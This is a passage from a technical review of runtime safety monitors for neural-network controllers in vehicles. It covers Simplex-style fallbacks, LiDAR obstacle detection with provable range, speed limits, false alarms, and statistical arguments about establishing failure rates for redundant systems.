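The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, or two to three a year, which killed 24 people. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

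These numbers show that a simple fallback can work in daily service alongside a controller that nobody can verify. They are weaker evidence of the fallback's reliability, because each save is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and the counts come from organisations that built the system. The counts also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and times it pulled up unnecessarily. Fighter Sweep reports that its author had not met an F-16 pilot who disliked the system, which suggests that needless interventions are rare, but it doesn't count them.

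The task is also unusually well suited to this approach. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and there is nearly always free space above. A car in a city has none of these advantages. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override the system, so this case doesn't meet the premise that the unverified controller has no other route to the actuators.

### Needless interventions

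The theorem would also hold for a monitor that rejected every action, but the car would then never move. The architecture's usefulness therefore depends on how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

A common cause of needless interventions, according to Kim and colleagues, is that the monitor tests whether the fallback would succeed, even if the network's own plan is safe. Suppose the network intends to change lanes 30 metres before an obstacle. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor will take over at 36 metres because the fallback can't use the free lane. Hasuo mentions a proposal to add swerving to the permitted responses, which lets the car get closer before the monitor has to intervene.

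A level crossing causes a more serious problem. Suppose a car approaches the tracks at 10 m/s and must not stop within a zone of 10 metres around them. Eventually it reaches a check at which waiting one more interval to brake would make it stop inside the zone. Model predictive shielding then brakes immediately, and the car stops before the tracks. The same happens each time the car tries to cross at this speed, so it never gets across.

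A method called gatekeeper solves this by also checking later moments for switching to the fallback. If the car follows the network for about another second, its stopping point will be beyond the tracks, so gatekeeper lets it cross. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the network keep control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it can do so in other states too. However, gatekeeper has to predict what the network will do during that second. This is easy for a controller with a known formula but hard for a network that responds to camera images. If the prediction is wrong, the car may have to brake on the tracks.

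A system can also have more than one fallback. The network may act only in states from which a fallback can recover, so adding a second fallback that handles other states gives the network more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to mobile robots that follow a path. During operation, the system determines which fallback suits the current situation and from which states that fallback can recover. The analysis also covers switching between fallbacks, which could be dangerous even if each fallback is safe on its own. The robot remained safe under deliberately introduced faults and with a network trained by imitation.

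Researchers have also tried to measure or adjust how strict a filter is. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) adds a probabilistic limit on restrictiveness to the usual safety guarantee. Whenever this filter approves an action, it also has a sequence of further actions that ends in a safe state, which it can use if it rejects the next proposal. In *AnySafe* (2025), the filter for a robot that sweeps objects across a surface has an adjustable threshold. Both tested settings kept the objects out of the forbidden area, and the stricter one kept them further from it. This result comes from an experiment with 15 replayed movements per setting, not from a proof.

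*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that evaluations of such filters report false alarms and completed tasks as well as safety. A filter that avoids every collision by stopping often has not solved the problem.

### No safe place to stop, and rules that conflict

The fallback must bring the machine to a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely. A car in front of a wall can do this by stopping, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier study of driving architectures, which found that reaching a safe stop takes an indefinite time and can take several minutes. A fallback that has to drive through traffic for minutes must detect lanes and other vehicles, which makes it hardly simpler than the controller it replaces.

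In the paper's own design, the last resort is to brake without any sensor information, and the model treats the car as safe as soon as braking starts. This assumption makes the proof possible but leaves out the risk that remains while the car slows down.

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei et al., 2023), a delivery vehicle monitors the area it needs for braking and makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle there. Only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or in a remote control centre, can release the brake. This prevents the vehicle from driving off too early, but the vehicle may block the road until someone responds. The safety case also depends on the radio link and on how quickly the driver can understand the situation.

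Safety rules can also require opposite actions. In Prebet and colleagues' highway theorems, for example, the safe response is to brake for a car in front but to accelerate away from one behind. Suppose a car must brake at 3 m/s² or more to avoid an obstacle ahead, but braking harder than 2 m/s² would cause a collision with the car behind. No acceleration satisfies both rules, so a barrier function filter has no valid action to choose. *Physical AI* notes that such filters need a separate fallback for when the calculation fails.

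Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver behind is to blame in this case for not keeping a greater distance, so the car may brake as hard as it needs to. But the passengers may still be in a collision. To avoid one, the monitor would have to intervene before the rules conflict, so it would have to check whether the car can satisfy all of them together in the future, instead of checking each one separately.

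Safety rules can also prevent the car from finishing its task. Kobayashi and colleagues note that a car that has to pull over may get trapped in its lane if it considers only its distance from the car ahead. They use an extension of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that avoids this by working backwards from the stopping place to find the conditions for each earlier manoeuvre. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command leaves the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering restricted areas.

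## When the monitor must also perceive: obstacle detection in driving

The braking monitor in a Simplex system compares the gap to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. If the monitor gets that gap from the driving networks, it cannot detect obstacles that they miss. When the networks miss a stationary truck, the monitor's data show an empty road, so it lets the car accelerate into the truck.

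Crash investigators have also reported missed obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. The software failed to detect a truck in one, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash attenuator (a cushion at the end of a barrier) in a third. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

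The group works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and includes Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture. Their solution is to give the monitor its own obstacle detector, which contains no neural network and has provable limits.

### What a monitor needs to know about an obstacle

A monitor that only has to prevent collisions can perceive much less than the driving software, which has to distinguish a cyclist from a van because they move differently. Bansal and colleagues show that reaching a destination without touching any obstacle depends only on the combined region that the obstacles cover, so the monitor doesn't need to know what they are or where one ends and the next begins. Height matters only for objects that the car can pass under, such as overhead signs. The monitor can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, because avoiding the nearer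 one is enough.

Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more serious than underestimating it. An underestimate makes the car brake too early, but an overestimate may keep it from stopping in time, so overestimates need a strict limit.

### A detector with a provable range

The detector uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The group took its example values from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. Waymo's main LiDAR has 64 lasers stacked vertically, 2.2 metres above the ground. As the sensor rotates, it records one column of 64 distances after another.

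An existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, works through each column from the bottom up and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees between two points on a vertical surface. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, a threshold the group set, the algorithm marks that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

The algorithm provably detects any vertical obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has some slope α, and the line between the two obstacle points has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so one of them must be at least 45, which is well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if α exceeds the threshold.

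The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The exact minimum height follows a jagged curve, and Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above it. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the threshold. They also analysed sloping roads, tilted surfaces, measurement noise, and obstacles that start above the ground, like the body of a car.

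The guarantee holds under three conditions:

- Every beam returns from the first solid object it meets. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can violate this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which at 75 metres means just under 18 cm.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the Waymo sensor, this excludes anything within 6.7 metres, so other sensors have to cover that area.

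The group also tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, all in clear weather. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were outside the 6.7 metres and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the labels accepted the detections for 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

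This result fits the theory, because the calculated minimum height was below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's range. But the researchers who proposed the method also judged the doubtful cases, and the test didn't count false alarms. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The researchers left Depth Clustering's further steps, which make its detections more precise, to future work.

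*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same approach to air taxis. The safety layer has the expected distance to the landing target, so a shorter LiDAR reading in that direction means that something is standing on the target.

### From detection range to speed limit

A car is safe from a missed obstacle only if it can stop within the distance at which the detector is certain to find it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, which continues the design of *Synergistic Redundancy*, turn this into a speed limit. For the default LiDAR in LGSVL, a driving simulator, the line is

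height ≥ 0.037x − 0.034, in metres.

An obstacle one metre high is therefore certain to be found within 27.9 metres. If the system takes *L* seconds to react and the brakes deliver 7.5 m/s², a car at speed *v* needs vL + v²/15 metres to stop. Setting this equal to the available distance *D* gives the maximum safe speed:

v = −7.5L + √((7.5L)² + 15D)

The table shows the results for a reaction time of half a second and no extra safety margin.

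| Lowest obstacle the car must avoid | Guaranteed detection distance | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) |
| 0.5 m | 14.4 m | 11.4 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 1.0 m | 27.9 m | 17.1 m/s (61 km/h) |
| 1.5 m | 41.5 m | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) |

The minimum obstacle height is a policy decision. The group's example of a safety standard uses obstacles 10 cm high, which would limit a car with this sensor to about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). A LiDAR with more beams in the same field of view would allow higher speeds.

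Bad weather lowers the limit further because it shortens the sensor's range. Using typical values for how strongly air weakens the beam, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the car should slow to about a third of its normal limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. In dense fog, a limit of 17.7 m/s would become 1.8 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and even that may be too fast if the road is icy.

### Two layers and a fault handler

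Perception Simplex has a mission layer and a safety layer. The mission layer is complete driving software with neural networks, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The safety layer runs Depth Clustering. A fault handler compares the obstacles that the two layers report to find any that the mission layer missed.

If the car could hit a missed obstacle within the time it needs to stop, the fault handler applies the emergency brake. Otherwise, it only passes the information to the mission layer. It also enforces the speed limit, and when fog becomes too dense for the detector to work at all, it can direct the car to stop somewhere safe.

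The team tested the design in LGSVL by having the car approach a stationary vehicle. They combined eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, with ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, and ran each combination ten times. In one version of the system, they made the fault handler treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed. In another, Apollo failed at the start and the car braked immediately, which is the best any emergency brake could do.

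The calculated speed limit for this set-up was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). At starting speeds below it, the two versions behaved identically, so waiting for the detector caused no additional collisions. Above the limit, the car sometimes still stopped in time, partly because false alarms had made it brake early. The safety layer's detector took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the corresponding step in Apollo. But both layers ran on the same machine, so the tests do not show whether a fault in one could disturb the other.

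The guarantee is narrower than the general Simplex theorem, which holds for anything the network proposes. Here the safety layer intervenes only while the mission layer is unaware of the obstacle. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the networks overlook it, the safety layer brakes. It releases the brake as soon as the networks detect the deer, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues chose this because hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and the safety layer can't tell which is worse. But the safety layer also wouldn't intervene if the networks detected a truck and drove into it anyway.

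### Asking the planner for a second proposal

Perception Simplex can respond to a dangerous missed obstacle only by stopping the car. It has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for a van parked beside the lane. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues presented in May 2026, reduces such stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

In one direction, the safety layer tells the mission layer why it has rejected an action:

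1. The mission layer proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against its constraints, such as the positions of obstacles.
2. If the action satisfies them, the car carries it out.
3. If not, the safety layer sends the constraints to the mission layer, which calculates a new action.
4. The safety layer checks the new action as well. If this one also fails, the fallback brakes.

Theorem 1 states that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints. It assumes that the check never approves an action that violates them, that the car starts in a recoverable state, that the fallback can always keep the car in one, and that the safety software is operating within its proven limits. The theorem follows directly from these assumptions, because the first two possible actions must pass the check and the third is safe by assumption.

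This theorem covers one decision. Its assumptions don't require the mission layer's proposed action to leave the car in a recoverable state, so the designer has to add that requirement to the constraints to protect a whole journey. The algorithm also sets no deadline for the second proposal, and at 17.7 m/s the car travels 1.8 metres during each tenth of a second of waiting.

### Using learned lane detection in the safety layer

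Information can also flow the other way, from the neural network to the safety layer. Safety standards normally prohibit this because an unverified component could then corrupt a verified one. Synergistic Simplex allows it for lane detection, which the safety layer uses to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

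Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph to decide which outputs the safety layer may use. Each function is a node, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first and can be affected by its faults. Two functions are independent if no path along the arrows leads from either to the other. An output is allowed only if the function that produces it is independent of the mission layer's obstacle detector.

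Under Theorem 2, if the lane boundaries are correct and the mission layer misses an obstacle, that fault has zero probability of making the car's final command unsafe. Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee. Theorem 4 excludes functions upstream of the obstacle detector, because one fault there could both hide the obstacle from the network and cause an error in the safety layer. The team also excludes downstream functions, because they would create a loop that the team's model doesn't cover.

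They compare the need for correct lane information to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. This argument is only partly convincing. A brief lane error might be harmless in Perception Simplex, but it could cause the new design to place a stopped truck in the adjacent lane and cancel the emergency brake.

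The paper's Theorem 3 shows the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane error alone makes the final command unsafe 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur together, the command is unsafe 92% of the time with the network alone, 20% with Perception Simplex, and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but the theorem proves only that Synergistic Simplex is no worse than the network alone.

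### The measured gain

The main tests ran a driving network called TransFuser++ in CARLA, another driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times past an obstacle in the next lane and ten times towards one in its own lane.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in its own lane | Routes completed past an obstacle in the next lane | Average time on completed routes |
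|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane detection only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane detection prevented many unnecessary stops in this scenario. The car still took about 44% longer than with the network alone, which drove faster than the proven speed limit. But the roads had no other traffic, the weather was clear, and the team assumed correct lane boundaries throughout, so the tests did not measure the risk of using lane detection.

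TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so the team tested second proposals separately, in the nuPlan simulator. There the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, whereas in CARLA it had always stopped. The two experiments used different planners and simulators, so the improvement can't be credited to the new link alone. Nobody has yet tested both links in the same car.

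### When independent functions share a sensor

Lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, so no path in the graph leads from one to the other. They count as independent even if they share a sensor or a network. In the CARLA tests, one network calculated both from the same camera images and LiDAR data. If a low sun blinds the camera, that network may misplace the lane boundaries and miss the truck at the same moment.

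This is close to the situation that Theorem 4 forbids. The safety layer may not use data from a step upstream of the obstacle detector, but it may use lane boundaries that have inherited a fault from that step. Theorem 2 still holds, because it applies only when the lane boundaries are correct. It does not cover how often they are wrong at the same time as the network misses an obstacle, and a shared cause makes this happen more often than the separate error rates suggest.

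Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work and leave sensor failures to other methods. A stricter definition of independence would require the two functions to share no source in the graph. Lane boundaries from a stored map and satellite positioning, for example, could meet this definition. Even then, a LiDAR fault could affect both the driving network and the safety layer, and Perception Simplex has the same weakness.

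### Obstacles that move

The guarantees of both architectures also assume that obstacles stand still. According to the paper, the guarantees still hold for obstacles moving away from the car, such as traffic ahead on a motorway with separate carriageways. This case is useful, although the LGSVL tests were limited to 64 km/h, well below normal motorway speeds.

Crossing and oncoming traffic is not covered. Stopping from 17.7 m/s at 7.5 m/s² takes 2.4 seconds. In that time, an oncoming car at 10 m/s comes 24 metres closer, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane. The pedestrian could be beside the car's lane when the car needs to start braking and in the middle of the lane when the car arrives. Lane detection makes this limitation more serious, because Synergistic Simplex would at first only release the throttle for her, while Perception Simplex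 would be more likely to brake.

### False alarms

A detector that doesn't classify obstacles can't distinguish a harmless object from a dangerous one, and it may also report something that isn't there. *Synergistic Redundancy* states that false alarms reduce performance but are not critical to safety. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević argue in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* that they can be, because a false alarm can make the car brake suddenly when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

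They are right about ordinary traffic. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the one in front makes an emergency stop for no reason. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow down. It therefore needs 30 metres more than the first car to stop, but the gap is only 20 metres, so the cars collide.

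The study, which involved the Austrian company TTTech Auto, examines a commander that plans the car's path and a monitor that checks it. Both calculate the free space around the car, and the monitor rejects any path that leaves the space it calculated. The monitor is deliberately simpler, so its outlines of other vehicles are less precise. If the commander plans to pass 0.8 metres from a parked car but the monitor adds a one-metre margin of uncertainty around that car, the monitor will reject a safe path.

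Mehmed and colleagues solve this by having the monitor send its free space to the commander before the commander plans. The commander then uses only the area that both have marked as free, so the monitor will accept the resulting path. A faulty monitor can't lead the commander to use occupied space, because the overlap can only be smaller than the commander's own area, or the same size. The car may take a less comfortable route as a result. Synergistic Simplex also gives the planner the constraints, but only after rejecting its first proposal.

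The proof uses k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that *k* correct steps in a row are always followed by another. Building the model and proof took an expert less than a month, and a laptop checks the properties in seconds. The theorem is that when the commander and the monitor both work correctly, the system's output is the one an ideal system would give. If the monitor is faulty, the system may still reject a good path.

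The model represents free space only abstractly and assumes that two correctly working components always leave enough common space for a path. On a narrow street, a cautious monitor could leave no room for one. The proof also doesn't rule out stops for phantom obstacles, because a monitor that reports one counts as faulty. Such errors would have to be extremely rare, since at ten scans per second, one in a million scans would cause an emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving.

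Requiring the obstacle to appear in two successive scans would remove many of these stops, but it would delay braking by a tenth of a second. Raising the 10-degree threshold in Depth Clustering would also make the detector less sensitive, but an obstacle that only one beam hits might then have to be taller or closer before detection is certain. Either change can lower the highest speed from which the car can provably stop in time.

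## How the failure rate of a redundant system can be established

The guarantees of Perception Simplex and similar designs depend on assumptions, such as working sensors and correct lane boundaries. A safety case also needs to state how often such assumptions fail at the same time as the network. The most direct way to find out is to test the complete system on the road and count the accidents.

### How many hours without an accident

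Suppose that a system has accidents at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it drives for *T* hours without one is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough for this probability to fall to 5%. Since e⁻³ is just under 0.05, this takes about

T = 3/r

hours without an accident. A single accident during the test raises the 3 to 4.7.

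Safety engineers often aim for an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours. Testing for that rate takes three billion hours, which is more than 340,000 years for one car driving day and night.

The target failure rate comes from aviation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) repeats a calculation for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. It assumes that each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each. If none of these hundred failures is to happen in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur only about once in a billion hours.

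Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrive at the same target for cars. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Others may accept a less strict target, but even showing that a car is no worse than a human driver would take three million hours without a death, or 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock, who made this kind of calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), got 275 million miles because they started from a lower human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

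A fleet of driverless taxis can be compared with human drivers on common, less severe crashes long before it can be compared on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about one death over 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death, so the absence of deaths would prove little. But if human drivers have, for example, one minor injury crash per million miles, they would have about 100 over that distance, and a fleet with 50 would clearly be doing better. At 30 miles per hour, 100 million miles takes only about three million hours, a thousandth of the three billion needed to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

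The miles being compared also have to come from similar roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a developer can easily collect miles on empty roads, where there is nobody to collide with.

### Shortcuts that don't shorten the test

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against proving such low rates by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

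A program's failure rate falls as developers test it and fix each bug they find, so they could instead try to extrapolate this trend with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the fitted curve reaches the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The equivalent times for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

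Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject two further shortcuts. One is to count how often a human safety driver has to take over. This gives more data than counting accidents, but the relation between takeovers and accidents may not hold in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. The other is to drive the miles in a simulator. A simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy may still be wrong about a new one. For example, the new policy might do something odd once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it will miss the accident.

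Any change to the planning software also restarts the count, because it may have introduced a new fault. This is a serious problem for a network that its developers keep retraining. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) presents the view of Wayve, a company that develops learned drivers. Wayve expects the safety argument to use a large and changing body of driving data, along with redundant methods that prevent specific failures. It considers how to revalidate the learned driver quickly after a change an open question.

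### The saving from independent channels

Redundancy seems to make a low failure rate easier to establish. If two channels each fail at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is below 10⁻⁹. Showing a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ takes only 100,000 hours of driving per channel, which a hundred cars could complete in six weeks.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a version with three subsystems, each using a different technology. Every subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. A subsystem can make two kinds of dangerous mistake: it can miss a danger, or it can report one that doesn't exist and make the car brake hard for no reason. The proposal doesn't require full independence. For each kind of mistake, it assumes that any two subsystems satisfy

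P(both wrong) ≤ c × P(first wrong) × P(second wrong).

If the subsystems' mistakes are independent, *c* is 1. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most *p* per hour, the whole system makes a dangerous mistake with a probability of at most 6cp², because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With *c* = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires a *p* of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 230,000 hours of data to show. The paper gives the order of magnitude of this figure, 10⁵ hours.

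Developers can replay the same recordings to test each update of the perception software, because what a sensor detects depends only slightly on how the car drives. This doesn't work for the planner, because other drivers react to what the car does. But if developers keep adjusting the perception software until it does well on those recordings, they need new ones for a fair test.

The saving in data depends entirely on *c*. Doran and Reif's two convolutional digit readers gave the same wrong answer about 150 times as often as independence would predict. If *c* were 150 for the driving subsystems, each would need almost three million hours of data instead of 230,000. Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example, in which three programs with majority voting each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails is about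 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

### Why testing can't confirm independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a low *c* with an argument from physics. Radar works well in bad weather but can misjudge metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while LiDAR may report one that isn't there because its beams reflect off droplets. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't provide a value for *c*, and the argument covers only the causes that someone has thought of. The software that processes sensor data can also be a shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor readings, and the aircraft had no diverse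 backup for it.

Measuring *c* directly would require the long test that the engineers wanted to avoid. Suppose that the two channels in the first example record the same 100,000 hours and never fail together. By the 3/r rule, this shows only that they fail together less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The engineers already knew this, because two channels can't fail together more often than either one fails. To show that joint failures occur less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, they would have to record three billion hours without one.

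A long test without joint failures can therefore be misleading. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a three-version system, which is less than 1/300 of the true rate.

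Experiments like Knight and Leveson's could reject the assumption that programs fail independently because their programs failed often enough for shared failures to appear. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence but never confirm it for systems with extremely low failure rates. They are no more hopeful about a general formula for predicting joint failures, because validating it would require even more testing than validating a single system. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that scientific evidence can support only fairly modest claims of reliability.

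### One complex channel and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A demand is a situation in which the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults.

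Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if no demand would ever make it fail, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
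3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't depend on which demand occurs. Knowing it doesn't change the probability that A fails on this one.

The third step allows the multiplication:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The usual objection to multiplying is that both channels tend to find the same inputs hard. In the notation used for diverse software, both fail with probability E[θ_A θ_B]. But θ_B(x), the probability that B fails on a particular input x, can't be larger than p_B for any input, because a failure on even one input makes B imperfect. Replacing θ_B with the constant p_B gives

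E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ p_B × E[θ_A] = p_A × p_B.

The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails on exactly the inputs that are hardest for A. It would be useless if both channels were complex, because each would almost certainly have some fault and p_B would be close to 1.

For a car, A could be the driving network and B an emergency brake with its own obstacle detector. Suppose the car has to brake for an obstacle once every ten hours, the network fails to do so at most once in 10,000 times, and there is a 1% chance that the emergency brake has a design fault. The car then hits an obstacle on at most one demand in a million, or 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Testing that the network meets its limit takes 30,000 demands, or 300,000 hours of driving. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour by driving the complete system would take 30 million hours.

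Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible down to a p_A of about 10⁻⁴. The demands in the test must occur with the same frequencies as in real operation, and someone must be able to judge reliably whether the channel handled each one correctly.

### Where the second number comes from

The 1% is harder to justify, because B either has a fault or doesn't, and no test of B alone can measure a probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a random choice from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. Then p_B is the share of those programs that are imperfect.

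A company could try to estimate this share from its track record. By the same rule as for test hours, it would need 300 comparable monitors, all known to be perfect, to claim a p_B below 1% with 95% confidence. A claim of 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 monitors. In practice, experts judge the number from evidence including a formal specification, a proof that the implementation meets it, and tests without failures. If this work reveals a fault during the final assessment, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers must replace the whole channel.

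Littlewood and Rushby think probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible. They argue that long operation without failures is better explained by software having no faults than by its having faults but very rarely failing. They acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing these probabilities, so they use the cautious value of 10⁻² in their example.

A proof alone doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel transfer. The one rated healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented it from sending commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed. According to Littlewood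 and Rushby, the underlying flaw was in the requirements, which specified the wrong way to assess the computers' health. They recommend that monitors check properties from the safety case for the whole system, such as the minimum fuel in each tank, instead of the detailed requirements for one component.

Such a mistake can affect both channels. If A fails in a test because the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, they should also have less confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for causes common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a cause exists:

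P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

If *C* is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The value of *C* follows practice in Britain, where assessors often reject any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the analysis. The recommended limit there for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵.

This term can easily dominate the bound. In the driving example, a *C* of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and even a much better network would hardly lower the bound. Littlewood and Rushby concede that *C* may be too pessimistic for systems that need extreme reliability, because it must also account for any link between the assessors' beliefs about the two channels.

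Another method doesn't require the assessors' beliefs about p_A and p_B to be independent. It multiplies the two bounds and adds the doubts about them. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, their doubts add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The method gives no bound on the failure rate for the remaining 15%.

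### Can a driving monitor be perfect?

The proof for the LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex doesn't cover thick fog, where the detector will eventually miss an obstacle. If the demands include all weather, the detector is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than p_A.

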